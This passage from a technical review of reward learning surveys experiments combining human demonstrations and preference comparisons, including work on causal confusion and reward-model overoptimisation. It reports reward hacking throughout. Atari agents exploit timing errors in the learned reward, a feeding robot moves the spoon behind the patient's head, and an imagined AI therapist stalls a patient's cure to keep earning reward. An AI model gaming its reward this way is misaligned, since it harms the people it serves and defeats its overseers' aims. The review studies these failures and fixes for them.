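Suppose a judge scores segments by bootstrapped return, which includes an estimate of future reward, but the learner assumes the judge uses partial return. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the judge compares single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With this learned reward and the same rate of orders, the van keeps loading forever if the delivery reward is above about 1.08.

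The risk is greatest when an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in a state that leads to them. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a learned reward, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that keeps persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute but never moves on to longer periods, because curing the patient would end its rewards. The theorem covers only the three-state task. The game shows that something similar can happen in practice, but not how common it is.

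### Which errors disappear with more data

Some experts are still learning the task. Suppose a new driver with w = 5 picks roads at random for ten days and then follows the softmax rule with β = 1. A learner that treats all her trips as expert behaviour will estimate w at about 4.4 after 100 days and 4.9 after 1,000. More data helps here because the ten random days make up a shrinking share of it.

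Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can learn from such a person. In one of their models, they assume only that her average loss per step, compared with the best policy, approaches zero. In a task with a single state, if an observer always treats her latest action as the best one, his total loss exceeds the upper limit on hers by at most one step's reward. But no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards, because she may behave the same way whether the side street is slightly worse than the main road or much worse.

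In their other model, she follows the softmax rule using estimates that approach the true values. The observer can then estimate the sizes of the rewards from how often she takes each action, and the researchers prove a bound on the error.

Missing information creates a different problem. A chatbot sees a user's messages but not the user's goals, so two conversations can look identical at some point even though the users need different replies. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that assigns probabilities to the hidden facts and updates them after each observation. The learner's model of how the hidden facts change and produce observations is slightly wrong, so every update can add an error.

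If the hidden facts change in a way that makes the past matter less over time, these errors stay limited. After t updates, the average error in the probabilities is at most c(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), where c depends on how wrong the model is and α must be below 1. If α is 0.5, the average error is at most 2c however long the conversation lasts. More comparisons reduce the sampling error in the learned reward, but the error from the wrong model remains until someone improves the model.

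Villin and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations. They assume that the expert behaves as if following a reward close to the true one. The bound on the learner's loss then has one part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another proportional to the expert's own loss under the true reward. They write of the second part that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias." If the only error is in β, the bound on the expert's loss grows with the square of the relative error, so a 50% error contributes 25 times as much to that bound as a 10% error.

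This appears to conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding that an error in β does no harm. The results differ because Villin and colleagues evaluate a policy that follows a softmax rule, so a reward on the wrong scale makes that policy too random or not random enough. An agent that always took the best action would avoid this loss. Their bound also requires some nearby reward to explain the expert's behaviour in every available environment. The bound therefore doesn't limit the harm from the unnoticed road closure, because no nearby reward explains why a softmax driver never takes the side street.

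## Simulation experiments with comparisons and demonstrations

Most of the evidence on combining demonstrations with comparisons comes from simulations, where a program with access to the true reward can replace the human teacher and produce labels with almost no effort.

### Comparisons alone

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained policies from comparisons on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons of clips did nearly as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning on the hand-written reward. Agents trained with 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher hand-written reward did slightly better than agents trained directly on that reward. This may be because the learned reward was also higher for the steps that usually lead up to a success, which makes learning easier.

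The Atari games were harder. On Beam Rider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 answers from the program matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but on Breakout and Space Invaders the agents never caught up. People's answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. With 5,500 answers from people, the agent still couldn't beat the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people's answers worked better than the program's because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and an agent exploring at random rarely manages to overtake. However, each result with people comes from a single run, and on two of the robot tasks the judge was one of the researchers.

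The method also worked on a task with no existing reward function to measure it against. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips in under an hour, using 900 answers to preference comparisons.

### Adding demonstrations on Atari

A judge can only compare what the agent happens to do. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that explores at random almost never scores, so its clips give the judge little to choose between. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore started from recordings of an expert game tester:

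1. The policy trains on the demonstrations.
2. It plays the game, and an annotator compares pairs of clips lasting 1.7 seconds.
3. The reward model trains on the answers. In one version it also trains on automatic pairs, which rank a clip from a demonstration above a clip from the agent's early play.
4. The policy practises with the learned reward, while still training on the demonstrations.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with new clips.

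In most runs, the annotator was a program that had access to the game's score. The table compares average scores for the version with automatic pairs and 6,800 answers with those for the same learning algorithm trained on the true score.

| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
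| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Even with about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It exceeded human play in two, Pong and Enduro. Its average in Breakout was also above the expert's, but scores there varied a lot between runs, and Ibarz and colleagues don't count it. In the other six games the agent stayed well below the expert, so beating imitation did not require playing well.

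Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. They hurt performance in Enduro because the expert was worse than the agents. Phasing out training on the demonstrations improved performance in Enduro but worsened it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The automatic pairs similarly helped in games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling the ball behind the wall.

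Where demonstrations help, they take little human time. At an assumed rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours, while the demonstrations for a game took between 12 and 84 minutes to play. Ibarz and colleagues, who assume this rate, report that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent finds behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward but badly under the true one. To test for it, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward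 kept rising while the game score collapsed.

One cause was timing errors in the learned reward. It matched the true score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, so in some games an agent could collect reward by exploiting moments when the prediction was slightly early or late.

Lasting reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen. If comparisons keep coming in, clips of the exploit soon reach the annotator, which marks them as worse, and the reward model changes. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons throughout training. But the annotator in these experiments was a program that read the game's score, so an exploit could not mislead it. A person watching a 1.7-second clip might not notice the exploit.

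### Demonstrations as a first estimate

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations mainly to initialize the policy. Palan and colleagues (2019) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) instead used them to form an initial estimate of the reward. They applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations to get a probability distribution over reward functions, then repeatedly chose the comparison whose answer should be most informative and updated the distribution with that answer.

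Earlier, after ten trips on the main road, a learner gave a probability of 77% to w = 8 and 23% to the true value, w = 5. Suppose it now asks the driver to compare the side street with a 15.5-minute road that has no pedestrian blocks. With β = 1, she prefers the side street with probability 0.82 if w is 5 and 0.18 if w is 8. If she picks the side street once, the probability that w is 5 rises to 57%, and if she picks it a second time, it rises above 85%. The trips ruled out w = 2 but made the learner favor w = 8, which the comparisons corrected. In Palan and colleagues' user study, participants rated a robot taught this way as better at learning what they wanted than one taught by inverse reinforcement learning.

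Demonstrations can also narrow down the policies. BRIDGE, the method that Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) present in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, clones the expert and then considers only policies whose behaviour is close to the clone's. From these it repeatedly picks two that it is unsure about, runs both and asks which run is better. The permitted distance from the clone shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations. Over T comparisons, the total loss against the best policy is then at most roughly proportional to

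√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ_min)

where γ_min is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state and action that she visits at all. For T = 100, the first term falls from 8.3 with 100 demonstrations to 1.0 with 10,000.

The proof assumes that the expert is optimal, so it doesn't cover learning a policy better than the expert's. With unlimited demonstrations from an optimal expert, cloning alone would be enough, so the comparisons matter most when demonstrations are good but few. On two small discrete tasks and two simulated robots, BRIDGE had a lower total loss than either cloning or comparisons alone. The result depended on the permitted distance. If that distance was too large, the demonstrations hardly narrowed the search, and if it was too small, the search could exclude the best policy.

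### Turning demonstrations into rankings

A learner that only copies an expert is unlikely to do better than her. T-REX (2019) addresses this by learning from several demonstrations of different quality, ranked from worst to best. It cuts the demonstrations into segments, uses the ranking to label which segment in a pair is better, and fits a reward to these comparisons. Suppose a driver demonstrates market street and the side street and ranks the side street higher. The learner may conclude that fewer pedestrian blocks are better and choose the main road, which she never drove. This extrapolation can be wrong, because the ranking only shows that w is at least 1. If w is 2, the side street is the best of the three. D-REX, a follow-up, creates the ranking automatically by adding noise to the expert's behaviour and assuming that noisier runs are worse.

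Adversarial imitation with preferences, or AILP (Taranovic and colleagues, 2022), trains one reward network on two losses, one from a classifier like GAIL's and the other from people's comparisons. The two losses can conflict. If the expert sometimes takes the side street but judges prefer the main road, the first loss raises the side street's score and the second lowers it.

LEOPARD, which Brown and colleagues published in August 2025, ranks demonstrations against the agent's own runs, so it needs no classifier. They tested it on four simulated tasks with 16 runs each. They compared it with AILP and a two-stage method that applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations and then refines the reward with comparisons. LEOPARD outperformed both methods on all four tasks. On Half Cheetah, which simulates a running robot, it scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the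 best version of the two-stage method and 25 for the best version of AILP.

That margin is partly due to weak competitors. On a four-legged robot called Ant, inverse reinforcement learning with demonstrations alone scored up to 1,780, while the two-stage method, which used half as many demonstrations and added comparisons, scored −766 at best. On Cliff Walking, a small gridworld, demonstrations alone scored 849, more than LEOPARD's 670. Brown and colleagues also left out parts of AILP, including its initial exploration phase. And they set the amount of feedback to what LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, which may have been too little for the other methods.

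The experiments then varied the mix of feedback while keeping the total roughly constant, for example by using half as many comparisons and half as many demonstrations.

| Feedback given to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
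| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Combining comparisons with good demonstrations ranked first or second on three of the four tasks, but most of the differences from good demonstrations alone are small enough to be due to chance. Failed demonstrations helped on Cliff Walking, where the agent mainly has to learn what to avoid, but did worse on the two running robots. Brown and colleagues write that there is "no clear best combination", which is a fair reading of these results.

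### Using a demonstration to find the steps that matter

Because comparisons don't determine the reward for each step, a reward model trained on them alone can give nearly every step in a segment the same middling reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a demonstration to spread the credit less evenly. Their method, called SPW, finds the most similar moment in the demonstration for each step of a segment and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is

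exp(−d / h) / [the sum of exp(−d′ / h) over all steps in the segment]

where h controls how sharply the weights differ. With h = 0.7, three steps at distances 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. The Bradley–Terry model then compares the weighted sums of the rewards.

SPW was tested on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, using a fixed set of recorded behaviour, one demonstration, and either 100 or 200 comparisons. The success rates below are for 100 comparisons, averaged over the eight tasks.

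| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Comparisons only, same reward model | 45% |
| Clone the demonstration, then use comparisons | 42% |
| Fit a reward to the demonstration, then refine it | 22% |
| Add automatic pairs that favour the demonstration | 50% |
| SPW | 62% |

Two of the four ways of adding a demonstration did worse than leaving it out. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the demonstration in the first stage. It seems to conflict with BRIDGE, which also starts by cloning. But BRIDGE keeps its policies near the clone for the whole of training, and Ibarz and colleagues kept training on the demonstrations to the end. A single demonstration used once at the start may simply have too little influence later on. (The row with automatic pairs is labelled D-REX in the paper, but it pairs the expert with ordinary behaviour instead of adding noise, so it is closer to the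 automatic pairs on Atari.)

SPW has a smaller lead over LiRE, the best method that uses only comparisons. LiRE ranks whole lists of segments and averaged 54%. With 200 comparisons, it beat SPW on two of the eight tasks, and combining the two methods made the results worse. SPW can also give almost no weight to the step that made the judge reject a segment, because a disastrous step usually looks nothing like the demonstration.

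### One reward behind four kinds of feedback

All these methods need a way to decide how much one demonstration should count against, say, 25 comparisons. In *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), as in reward-rational choice, the probability of each piece of feedback under a candidate reward determines how much that feedback counts. A neural network outputs an average and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and the variance shows where the reward is still uncertain. A second network estimates the action values that some of the formulas need.

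Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and demonstrations follow the softmax rule over action values. MAVRL adds two other kinds:

- A rating from 1 to 5 shows which of five intervals the segment's return, plus some noise, falls into. The boundaries needn't be evenly spaced.
- A stop becomes more likely as the agent's mistakes add up. The chance of a stop at a given step is 1 − exp(−λ × the return lost so far), with older losses counting for less. With λ = 0.1, a van that has just lost 2 gets stopped with probability 0.18, and one that has just lost 6 with probability 0.45.

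Training on all the feedback together worked better than training a separate reward model for each kind and averaging them. On a gridworld with a cliff, the joint method scored 100 and the average of separate models scored 55, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. Separately trained models can differ in scale and in potential shaping, so their average may not mean much. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) had earlier combined feedback through an ensemble of such models.

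With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL came first or close to first on four of six tasks. But in the gridworlds it used 385 pieces of feedback, compared with 64 for comparisons alone and one for demonstrations alone. Baur and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same total for every mix, 64 pieces in the gridworlds and 256 in Lunar Lander, and capped the number of demonstrations. The last column shows the original result for all four kinds.

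| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Both | All four | All four, no shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 45 | 68 | 62 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70 | 61 | 60 | 53 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 75 | 45 | 56 | 46 | 95 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 94 | 112 | 94 |

In the gridworlds, much of the benefit of combining feedback types disappears when the total amount of feedback is equal. Demonstrations with ratings still did very well on the first two grids (99 and 88), so some pairs of feedback types do complement each other. Acrobot and CartPole, the other two tasks, were so easy that nearly every mix scored close to 100.

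Combining comparisons with demonstrations helped less. Even without the shared limit, when the learner had the full set of both, the combination beat the better of the two alone only on CartPole. On Lunar Lander, adding 256 comparisons to 32 demonstrations lowered the score from 116 to 76. In theory, extra data from a correctly modelled source shouldn't hurt on average, so the drop probably came from the approximate inference or the policy training.

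Combining demonstrations with comparisons helps most clearly when the agent can't find rewarding behaviour by itself, as in Montezuma's Revenge, or when the expert is good but demonstrations are few. It helps little when one kind of data is enough, and it can do harm when the expert is poor. Nobody has found a mix that works best across tasks. Testing different mixes with the same total number of demonstrations and comparisons isn't enough to identify the best one, since a demonstration usually takes longer to give than a comparison.

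### Programs as teachers

In the experiments of Brown and colleagues and of Baur and colleagues, programs answer in place of people. These programs have access to the true reward, and they make mistakes according to the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner uses to model them. Such experiments show how well an algorithm recovers a reward when its model of the teacher is correct, but not whether people behave like the model.

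The demonstrations are often artificial too. Brown and colleagues got theirs from agents trained on the true reward, and Gao and colleagues from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. On Cliff Walking, where reward is sparse, Brown and colleagues tried to imitate human intuition, so their program compared segments by how close the agent was to the goal. That was reasonable, but it assumed a particular way of valuing unfinished behaviour, and how judges do this is one of the main things researchers disagree about.

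*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, doesn't tell the learner how its simulated teachers are irrational, and warns that a standard Bradley–Terry learner may then infer preferences poorly. Baur and colleagues ran a similar test by making one kind of feedback much noisier than MAVRL assumed. When the comparisons were nearly random, the full mix of feedback kept 90% of its score on two gridworlds because the other feedback compensated. When the demonstrator acted almost at random but the learner assumed she was a near-perfect expert, the score fell from 100 to 38 on one grid and to 50 on the other. Comparisons and ratings alone scored 92 and 82 on those grids, so the learner would have done better without the demonstration.

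Real people differ from the programs in less regular ways. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human annotators mislabelled 5–10% of pairs, which had little effect in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Some of their deliberate answers were also unhelpful. They marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit at the restart. Training on human answers gave better results than training on the program's only in Beam Rider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

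Experimenters can also use the true reward to choose settings. For each mix of feedback in the equal-total experiment, Baur and colleagues ran 125 to 200 trials to choose the network size, the learning rate and the share of each kind of feedback. They picked the trial with the highest true return, a score that someone teaching a real robot would not have.

Gao and colleagues ran a small test in which experienced annotators gave 200 answers on each of two robot-arm tasks. SPW succeeded 56% and 70% of the time with these answers, compared with 41% and 64% when a program gave the answers. The results varied too much between runs to show that human answers work better, but on these two tasks SPW didn't depend on having a program give the answers.

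## Experiments in which the learner relies on the wrong cue

A learner that relies on the wrong cue can predict an expert's actions or a judge's answers almost perfectly and still behave badly. Suppose every crowded street in the van's training town also has a cycle rack. A reward model that penalises cycle racks instead of pedestrians will match every comparison from that town, including any that researchers hold back to test it. The error appears only when the van searches for the highest-scoring road and picks a crowded street without a rack.

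Researchers call this reliance on the wrong cue "causal confusion". It is a practical form of the ambiguity discussed earlier, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

### Copied policies

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard would make the network drive better, although it would have less information.

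Any input that reveals past actions can mislead a policy in the same way. If a van driver changes pedals every 20 seconds and the system records ten steps a second, she repeats her previous action 99.5% of the time. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong on only 0.5% of the recorded steps, but it never restarts the van after a stop.

De Haan and colleagues trained policies with and without the previous action in their input on two simple control problems and three Atari games. For the games, they printed the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen. Both kinds of policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, including the previous action improved predictions of the expert's moves but made the agent play worse.

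Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. It also averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though collisions varied too much for that gap to be strong evidence by itself.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy trains one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then searches for the subset that works best. The learner can run the resulting policies and compare their total rewards, or ask the expert about states where the policies choose different actions. On the control problems, running the policies identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. Asking the expert failed on the Atari games. The method also needs separate inputs for the true causes and the misleading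 cues, which raw images don't provide.

Later methods used more specific knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets only the previous action, and its learner does not need to practise in the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the system's starting state to find out which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, but they tested it on only two small control systems.

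The problem found in these older studies persists in current robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) lists policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It adds that models that turn images and written instructions into movements barely react to changes in the wording. Each case has needed its own fix, or laborious expert labelling as in DAgger, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Researchers also disagree about why the policies fail. Some earlier work attributed the failures to the unfamiliar states that a policy's own actions produce, rather than to confusion about causes. In one set-up that the paper analyses, the network's inputs already include part of the correct output. Copying it solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data would discourage the shortcut.

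### Reward models that pass the test and fail the task

Tien, He and colleagues found the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program judged the comparisons using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

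| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the worse policy had the higher learned reward, so poor policy training can't explain the failures.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth, which falls to zero at the mouth and becomes negative beyond it. The robot therefore received more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with success, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

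The dataset was probably less varied than the number of comparisons makes it look. A set of 324 trajectories has exactly 52,326 pairs, so the comparisons may all come from a few hundred runs.

Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task but didn't help on the feeding task, where the misleading cue was a relevant input used in the wrong way. When the simulated judge made mistakes, held-out accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

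Removing information about the food from the reward model's input cut feeding success from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so a reward model can need information that the policy doesn't need.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) links this failure to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the reward is correct.

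### Why optimisation makes reward errors worse

Choosing the option with the highest learned score favours options whose scores are too high. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers, and each answer's score is its true value plus an error. Value and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.5. Because value and error have the same variance, each accounts on average for half of a given score. The chosen answer therefore has a true value of about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if it had been chosen by true value.

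With 10,000 answers, the top score rises to about 5.4 and the true value of that answer rises to about 2.7. The gap between them has grown, but the chosen answer is still better than before. This always holds when the errors are normal and independent of the true value.

True value can fall as the sample grows if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 to its score. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average true value of about 1.6, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 only about 1.0, because the larger sample has a 63% chance of containing the trick.

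True value can fall if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model trained on answers in which longer was always better. The model keeps rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping. They expect that this kind of error was the main reason true value fell in their own experiments.

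Those experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which the researchers trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The large model's score followed

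- d(a − b × d) when choosing the best of n answers
- d(a − b × log d) when using reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b). The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before the score fell. A KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Their formula also implies that collecting fresh comparisons during training should raise the final score. This fits the Atari finding that updating the reward model prevented lasting reward hacking.

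DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the evidence that quality eventually declines is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

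In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias measured how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory resembles the example of the 100 answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a learner knows nothing about the rest. If true values are normally distributed, the gain over an average answer is therefore at most √(2 log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. This limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and only 5.2 for 300,000. A second limit, √(2K), applies when the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. The researchers therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to log M.

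Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest models with error-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two curves fit the results for these models almost equally well. The larger datasets had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest covered only two prompts, so part of the improvement may come from a greater variety of prompts.

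Both this experiment and the one by Gao and colleagues use the large model's score as the true value. They leave out another source of error, which is that human judges can prefer the wrong answer.

### Attaching reasons to preferences

When a comparison can't show why one option is better, the judge can explain the choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (March 2026), using simulated tasks in which a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. They swapped the colours for the test.

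ReCouPLe turns each trajectory and each reason into a list of numbers, then splits the trajectory's numbers into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the part aligned with the reason explain the judge's choice. One version also pushes the remaining parts of the two trajectories towards equal scores, so that colour can't explain the choice.

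With camera images, a standard reward model for picking up the cube was right on 83% of comparisons with the training colours and 17% after the swap. Accuracy that far below 50% means it was mostly choosing by colour. Training on two tasks with reasons raised accuracy after the swap to 71%, and training on four with reasons raised it to 96%. Four tasks without reasons gave 53%, so variety alone also helped. When the model received exact object positions instead of images, reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons still gave 78%, compared with 54% for the standard model. But in one pulling task, accuracy was lower with reasons (86%) than without them (91%).

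A program supplied all the reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always size. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect. A judge who gives a wrong reason could direct the model towards the wrong cue.

### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

Merker and colleagues use the demonstrations to decide which comparisons to ask for. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. Their system sorts a list of features into those the teacher handled consistently, those she neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the laptop, discards what they seemed to show about the person and assumes that the feature for a nearby apple has a weight close to zero. The most informative comparisons are then usually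 about the person.

Across 20 simulated cases, this method achieved 13.0% higher reward than standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% higher reward after ten. The largest gain in a single case was 30.8%, after four questions. In the study with 12 people, the method and a hint naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more than their separate effects would suggest.

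However, the researchers gave the system the correct sorting of features in that study. In simulation, the system sometimes sorted them wrongly and discarded useful information. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, rewards learned with hints improved at first and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. The method is also limited to questions about features on its list.

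### Repairing a hand-written reward

Preference-Based Reward Repair, which Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill present in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), starts from a reward that somebody has written and looks for its mistakes by optimising it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask a judge to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good.
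3. Learn a correction to add to the hand-written reward, using all the answers so far.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The correction stays close to zero on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. On other pairs, training tends to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better run's. For example, suppose a dispatcher forgets to include pedestrians in the reward, so the van takes the market street. When the judge prefers a main-road trip, the correction mostly lowers the score of the market-street trip and leaves the score of the main-road trip alone.

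The experiments simulated pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment, motorway traffic and tomato watering. After two rounds of corrections, the method beat every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic control. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. But each result averages only three training runs, and a program supplied the judgements.

The repaired rewards could still fail under further optimisation. In the insulin task, training a policy for longer on the final reward eventually made it perform worse. The researchers prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free judgements based on regret, whereas the experiments used noisy judgements based on return.

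### Specifying a reward without running the agent

Running a flawed policy to find its mistakes may be too dangerous or expensive outside a simulator. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method that avoids this step. Two language models discuss the task and write code for a few measurable features, with a plausible range for each. EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes within those ranges, and a judge chooses between them. For example, the judge might compare a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. EARS uses these choices to set the weight of each feature.

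In one test, the judge was a language model given a written description of the goal. The researchers compared how the learned reward and the true reward ranked 500 simulated runs, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For insulin treatment that puts the patient's health first, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward written directly by a language model scored 0.27. For traffic control that balances speed against safe distances, EARS scored close to zero, while the directly written reward scored 0.27. A much more detailed description raised EARS's traffic score only to 0.20.

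People have not yet judged these imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible. No policies were trained on the learned rewards. The 500 runs came from policies trained on the true reward, so they may contain few of the exploits that a policy trained on the learned reward would find.

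## Studies of how people demonstrate and compare

Studies with people can test the choice rules that researchers build into simulated teachers. According to Assmus and colleagues, most work on comparisons still assumes that people judge a segment by its partial return, so evidence about this assumption affects many existing methods.

### Which score people use

Knox and colleagues proposed regret in a 2022 paper and tested it there on people judging a delivery van in a simple computer game. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only people in the United States with a strong record on at least 100 earlier tasks. The van moves on a 10 by 10 grid. It gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. It also loses 1 for each move on plain road or 2 on brick, and a square may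 hold a coin (+1) or a roadblock (−1).

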